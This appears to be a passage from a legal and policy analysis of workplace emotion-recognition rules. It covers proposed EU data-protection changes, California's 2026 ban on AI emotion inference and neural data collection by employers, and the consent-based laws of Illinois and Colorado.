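People can currently demand a copy of the data an organisation holds on them without giving a reason. Under the proposal, an employer could resist such an access request by arguing that the worker wanted the data for some purpose other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. The GDPR also allows decisions made solely by automated means if they are necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, automation would no longer count as unnecessary just because a human could have made the decision equally well.

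*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a study of these changes by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. They considered how four cases in which regulators or courts had acted against abuses of workers' data would have gone under the amended law. In one, six Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue that Uber could have resisted more easily under the amended law. In another case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and the court found no proof of meaningful human intervention for three of them. The researchers think that under the amended law Uber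 could argue that automated fraud detection was necessary for the contract.

The method is good at identifying which legal arguments would become available, but it cannot show how judges would respond to them. Because the researchers chose cases that ended in enforcement or a successful claim, the comparison could hardly have shown any gains for workers.

The Commission defends the package as simplification that will make European firms more competitive, and estimates that it will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Some access requests do burden employers. A dismissed manager can ask for every email that mentions him, mainly to push his employer to settle, and someone has to read and redact thousands of messages. But the estimate covers the whole package and gives little indication of what this change would save. The Commission also did not carry out a full impact assessment.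 A narrower rule against excessive requests would cover the manager's request without anyone having to judge his motives.

The motive test would make emotion inference especially hard to challenge, because an access request is often the only way workers can discover it. An agent who suspects that a sentiment score reduced her bonus might request the score to help her recover the money. Her employer could call this an attempt to gather evidence and refuse. Although her supervisor can see the score, she would then have to go to the regulator or a court to obtain it.

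Ordinary employees would lose more from these changes than platform workers. Once a country has transposed the Platform Work Directive, platforms there must tell workers, without being asked, which data their systems monitor and which main parameters influence decisions, and only a human may suspend or terminate an account. An agent employed by a bank has no such separate rights under EU law. She would depend on the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems and on whatever remained of her GDPR rights.

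## California's ban of 2026

From 1 January 2027, employers in California may not use AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions, apparently including from written messages, or to collect data from their nervous systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the ban, Assembly Bill 1883, on 30 September 2026, and it became Chapter 853 of that year's statutes. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced it alongside three other laws on AI at work that the California Federation of Labor Unions had backed.

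The Act doesn't specify a start date. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

### Written messages and consent

CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) compiles the final text, its earlier versions and the Legislature's reports. The Act defines a workplace surveillance tool as any system that collects, or helps to collect, employees' data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviour, except through direct observation by a person. It prohibits employers from using such a tool, with AI, on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state".

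Aware seems to fit this description, because it collects chat messages and labels the mood in them. Public employers who opposed the bill also read the definition broadly, complaining that it covered Teams and Slack. The bill's history supports their reading. Early versions prohibited only technology that inferred emotions from "biometric data and physical state", such as facial expressions or heart rate. Legislators deleted that definition in April 2026, so the Act lacks the limit that the European Commission reads into the EU ban. An employer could reply that the sponsors' examples of emotion recognition all involved biometric signals, but the final text doesn't limit the ban to such signals.

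The Act does not define "emotional state", so an employer could argue that a "negative" label describes an opinion. Software that only records a worker's stated opposition to a new rota is probably lawful, but the argument is weaker for Aware, whose maker says it measures mood and feeling. The Act may also prohibit software that predicts stress from working hours, because the ban covers predictions and time-tracking tools count as surveillance tools. A manager could still infer stress from the same hours.

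The ban has no exception for consent or for collective agreements. California's Civil Code lets people waive a law made solely for their own benefit, but not one made for a public reason. One worker's consent can put pressure on colleagues to sign too, which is a good argument for treating the ban as a public protection, though an employer might argue that it protects only the worker who signs.

The ban applies only to employers, so workers may still monitor themselves. If a hospital gave a nurse a stress monitor that reported only to her, the hospital could argue that it was not using the device.

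### What the bill lost

The bill began as a much wider limit on surveillance. CalMatters' record of its versions shows how legislators narrowed it.

| Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Replaced the ban on emotion recognition technology with a ban on inferring emotional states |
| 18 May | Limited the facial recognition ban to inferences used for discipline or dismissal, and added an exemption for some federal work |
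| 2 July | Removed the limits on facial recognition and gait analysis, and the bans on inferring protected activity or protected status, such as religion or disability |
| 13 August | Removed independent contractors and workers' right to sue |
| 21 August | Removed the words "capable of", and allowed rather than required the Labor Commissioner to enforce the Act |

The July cuts matter most to workers who criticise their employer. Protected activity includes organising a union and discussing pay with colleagues. The bill's supporters had warned about Perceptyx, a company that said it could build a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to organise. The Act does not prohibit such an index unless it infers emotions. An employer could therefore delete "negative sentiment" from Mimecast's suggested rule for finding disgruntled staff and still search for messages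 about pay, if other labour laws allow it.

Removing contractors from the ban's coverage excluded most ride-hailing drivers and app couriers, whom a 2020 ballot measure allows companies to treat as self-employed. But companies cannot avoid the ban just by calling someone a contractor, because the Act defines employing someone as engaging, suffering or permitting them to work. In the EU, the Platform Work Directive gives drivers and couriers like these stronger protection than ordinary employees have.

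The ban appears not to protect job applicants, because it covers tools used "on employees". An employer could not analyse the face of a cashier applying for promotion but could analyse the faces of the outside candidates.

Removing "capable of" made the Act more workable. Any current general-purpose AI model can guess a writer's mood, so the July wording might have stopped an employer from using one to summarise staff emails. Under the final wording, the ban applies only if the employer uses the tool to infer emotions. That is harder to prove, because the same product can both summarise emails and score moods.

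### Patty, customers' moods and brainwave caps

Burger King told the Associated Press that Patty, the AI assistant in its headsets, was for coaching rather than tracking individuals, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Patty is a surveillance tool under the Act because it collects what cashiers say. But it can recognise "thank you" without inferring how a cashier feels, so it is probably lawful. It would probably become unlawful if it judged whether the thanks sounded sincere.

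In that case, Burger King's coaching purpose would not help, because the Act has no equivalent of the European Commission's allowance for training call-centre agents. Some evidence supports such an allowance. A Senate committee quoted a summary of Cornell University research, which found that AI monitoring leads people to complain more, work less productively and more often want to quit, unless they see it as supporting their development. But a ban without the allowance is easier to enforce.

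Software that scores a customer's mood is the hardest case. The ban covers tools used on "employees" to infer "an individual's" emotional state, and a customer is an individual. A bank that ranks angry callers to ring them back could argue that it uses the software on customers, not employees. An agent who takes the calls could answer that the software also records her, and that in April legislators replaced a reference to the worker's own emotions with the word "individual". But the same amendment removed a reference to collecting data on the public from the definition of a surveillance tool, so the bill's history does not settle the question.

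The bank's position would be much weaker if it grouped the callers' anger scores by agent to rate its staff. It would then be using the tool on employees to infer an individual's emotional state. On this reading, the Act prohibits a practice that the EU ban does not cover. A court could still decide that legislators meant to cover only employees' emotions.

*AB 1883* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an April hearing, describes the third tool, SmartCap, which the mining-equipment company Wenco sells. Its band measures brainwaves to detect fatigue and can warn a driver who is becoming drowsy, but the employer owns the data and can monitor it through a management application.

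Fatigue is probably not an emotional state, but the Act separately prohibits collecting neural data with AI. It defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, excluding anything inferred from non-neural information. Brainwave recordings plainly qualify. Skin conductance is less clear, because nerves control the sweat glands but the sensor measures sweat. A camera that tracks a driver's eyelids collects no neural data and is probably lawful.

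SmartCap's legality depends mainly on the safety clause. The Act lets employers use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. If the condition after "otherwise" does not apply to safety uses, a mine may use the cap to prevent accidents, and employers may infer emotions for safety reasons. If the condition also applies to safety uses, the clause permits only tools that the ban does not cover, and the cap is unlawful.

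Each interpretation has support. Until July, the bill's safety exception expressly excluded AI that made inferences from emotions or neural data. Legislators deleted that restriction, and the official summary then listed safety as an exemption. In August the summary stopped listing it, although the clause had not changed. Barnes & Thornburg (2026), a law firm writing before the governor signed the bill, took the stricter view that safety tools are lawful only if they fall outside the ban. But that reading would make the words "to ensure safety" pointless, and courts usually try to give every phrase some effect. The looser view has a serious drawback, since an employer could call almost any anger detector a precaution against violence.

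### The federal exemption

The Act also exempts some work on developing aircraft for national airspace, or products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes, but only if the employer needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. A company developing a fighter jet could measure test pilots' brainwaves if its federal contract reasonably required it, but could not score the moods of its payroll staff merely because it makes military aircraft. An airline that flies planes without developing them could not rely on the exemption.

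### Penalties and enforcement

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the Act does not define a violation. Barnes & Thornburg notes that enforcers might count by employee, by use or by incident. If a call centre unlawfully scored 200 agents on 40 calls each in one day, the maximum penalty would be $500 counting only the decision to use the software, $100,000 counting each agent, and $4 million counting each call. Legislators removed the words "per employee" in April, which helps employers who want a low count. A company might treat $500 as a minor business expense, so the counting method will largely determine whether the penalty deters anyone.

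The Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labour standards agency, can investigate, order an employer to stop temporarily, issue a citation or go to court. Public prosecutors can also sue, and courts may award punitive damages and legal costs. However, the general law giving prosecutors power over labour violations expires at the start of 2029 unless the Legislature extends it.

The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that enforcement would cost about $2.6 million in the first year and $2.5 million a year after that. According to an Assembly analysis, the Commissioner mainly handles wages and retaliation, and this kind of case is outside the office's usual work. Because enforcement is optional, complaints about emotion scores may wait behind claims for unpaid wages.

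Legislators deleted workers' direct right to sue, but the Act still contains a clause about penalties that "an employee" may recover. Workers may try to sue under another Californian law, the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek civil penalties on the state's behalf for violations of the Labor Code. The new ban is part of that code. Employers will reply that legislators would not have deleted one right to sue if they had meant to leave another open.

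Workers also have to find out about the software, and the Act does not require employers to tell them. Two bills, from 2025 and 2026, would have required advance notice of workplace AI or surveillance tools, but both stalled in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The report on Californian employers that Lansing describes recommends a right to know about such tools and a way for workers to enforce their own rights. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) reports that Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who called the new laws a breakthrough, also thinks workers need many more rights over technology.

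### The arguments over the bill

The union federation argued that emotion tools may be unreliable and biased, for example because they misunderstand cultural differences in expression and label some ways of speaking "aggressive". The advocacy group Oakland Privacy would object to the tools even if they worked. It argued that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of", and that employers could achieve any legitimate purpose by other means.

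The claim about other means is too broad, because it is hard to find an equally good substitute for an alarm that detects a drowsy driver.

A business coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce wanted limits on how employers could use the tools instead of a ban. It listed uses it thought the law should allow, such as detecting shouts for help, unsafe driving, theft and inappropriate behaviour towards customers, and studying how employees walk to organise a warehouse better. The final Act permits most of these, because legislators dropped the gait limits and software can detect a shout or swerving without inferring an emotion. The coalition's objection to a ban remains strongest where the emotion itself might be the warning sign, as when an employee is becoming violently angry. But an employer would still need evidence that the software could identify such people without falsely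 accusing many others.

Public employers added that their staff already had bargaining rights and protection against unfair dismissal. Those rights help workers after a manager uses an emotion score against them, but they do not prevent employers from scoring workers in the first place.

### States that rely on notice and consent

California's older privacy law gives people control over their data but does not ban its collection. Since 2023, employees of larger businesses have been able to see, correct and delete the personal information their employer holds, including inferences about them, and to limit the use of sensitive information. An employee who suspects that her employer scores her emotions could use this law to find out, then complain under the new one. The older law does not cover public employers or most small firms, but the new one does.

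In 2024, California became the second state, after Colorado, to give people privacy rights over their brainwave data, according to Pluribus News. Those rights let consumers restrict what companies do with the data. The 2026 Act bars employers from using AI to collect it, even if the employee consents.

Illinois has relied on consent since 2008. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a written release before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of face geometry. The law lets employers make signing a condition of employment and dismiss workers who refuse. Under the GDPR, consent given under that threat would not be free. The Illinois law requires a release only for collecting biometric data, so employers do not need one to use software that scores written messages.

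Yet Illinois workers can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that the restaurant chain White Castle could violate the law each time an employee scanned a finger. The company estimated it might owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 legislators changed the law so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans, which avoids the kind of dispute that California's penalty is likely to cause.

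Illinois has also had a law on AI in video interviews since 2020. Employers must tell applicants that AI may analyse the recording, explain in general terms how the AI works and get their consent beforehand. The law does not require employers to offer another kind of interview to applicants who decline. Applicants may therefore have to accept the analysis to be considered for the job, although they do learn what the software does, which Californian law may not guarantee at a small firm.

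Since July 2025, Colorado employers have been able to require workers to consent to the collection of biometric identifiers only for listed purposes, such as controlling access to secure places, recording working hours and improving safety. For most other purposes, employers may ask for consent but may not punish an employee who refuses. This comes closer to freely given consent than the Illinois rule does, although a manager may still know who refused.
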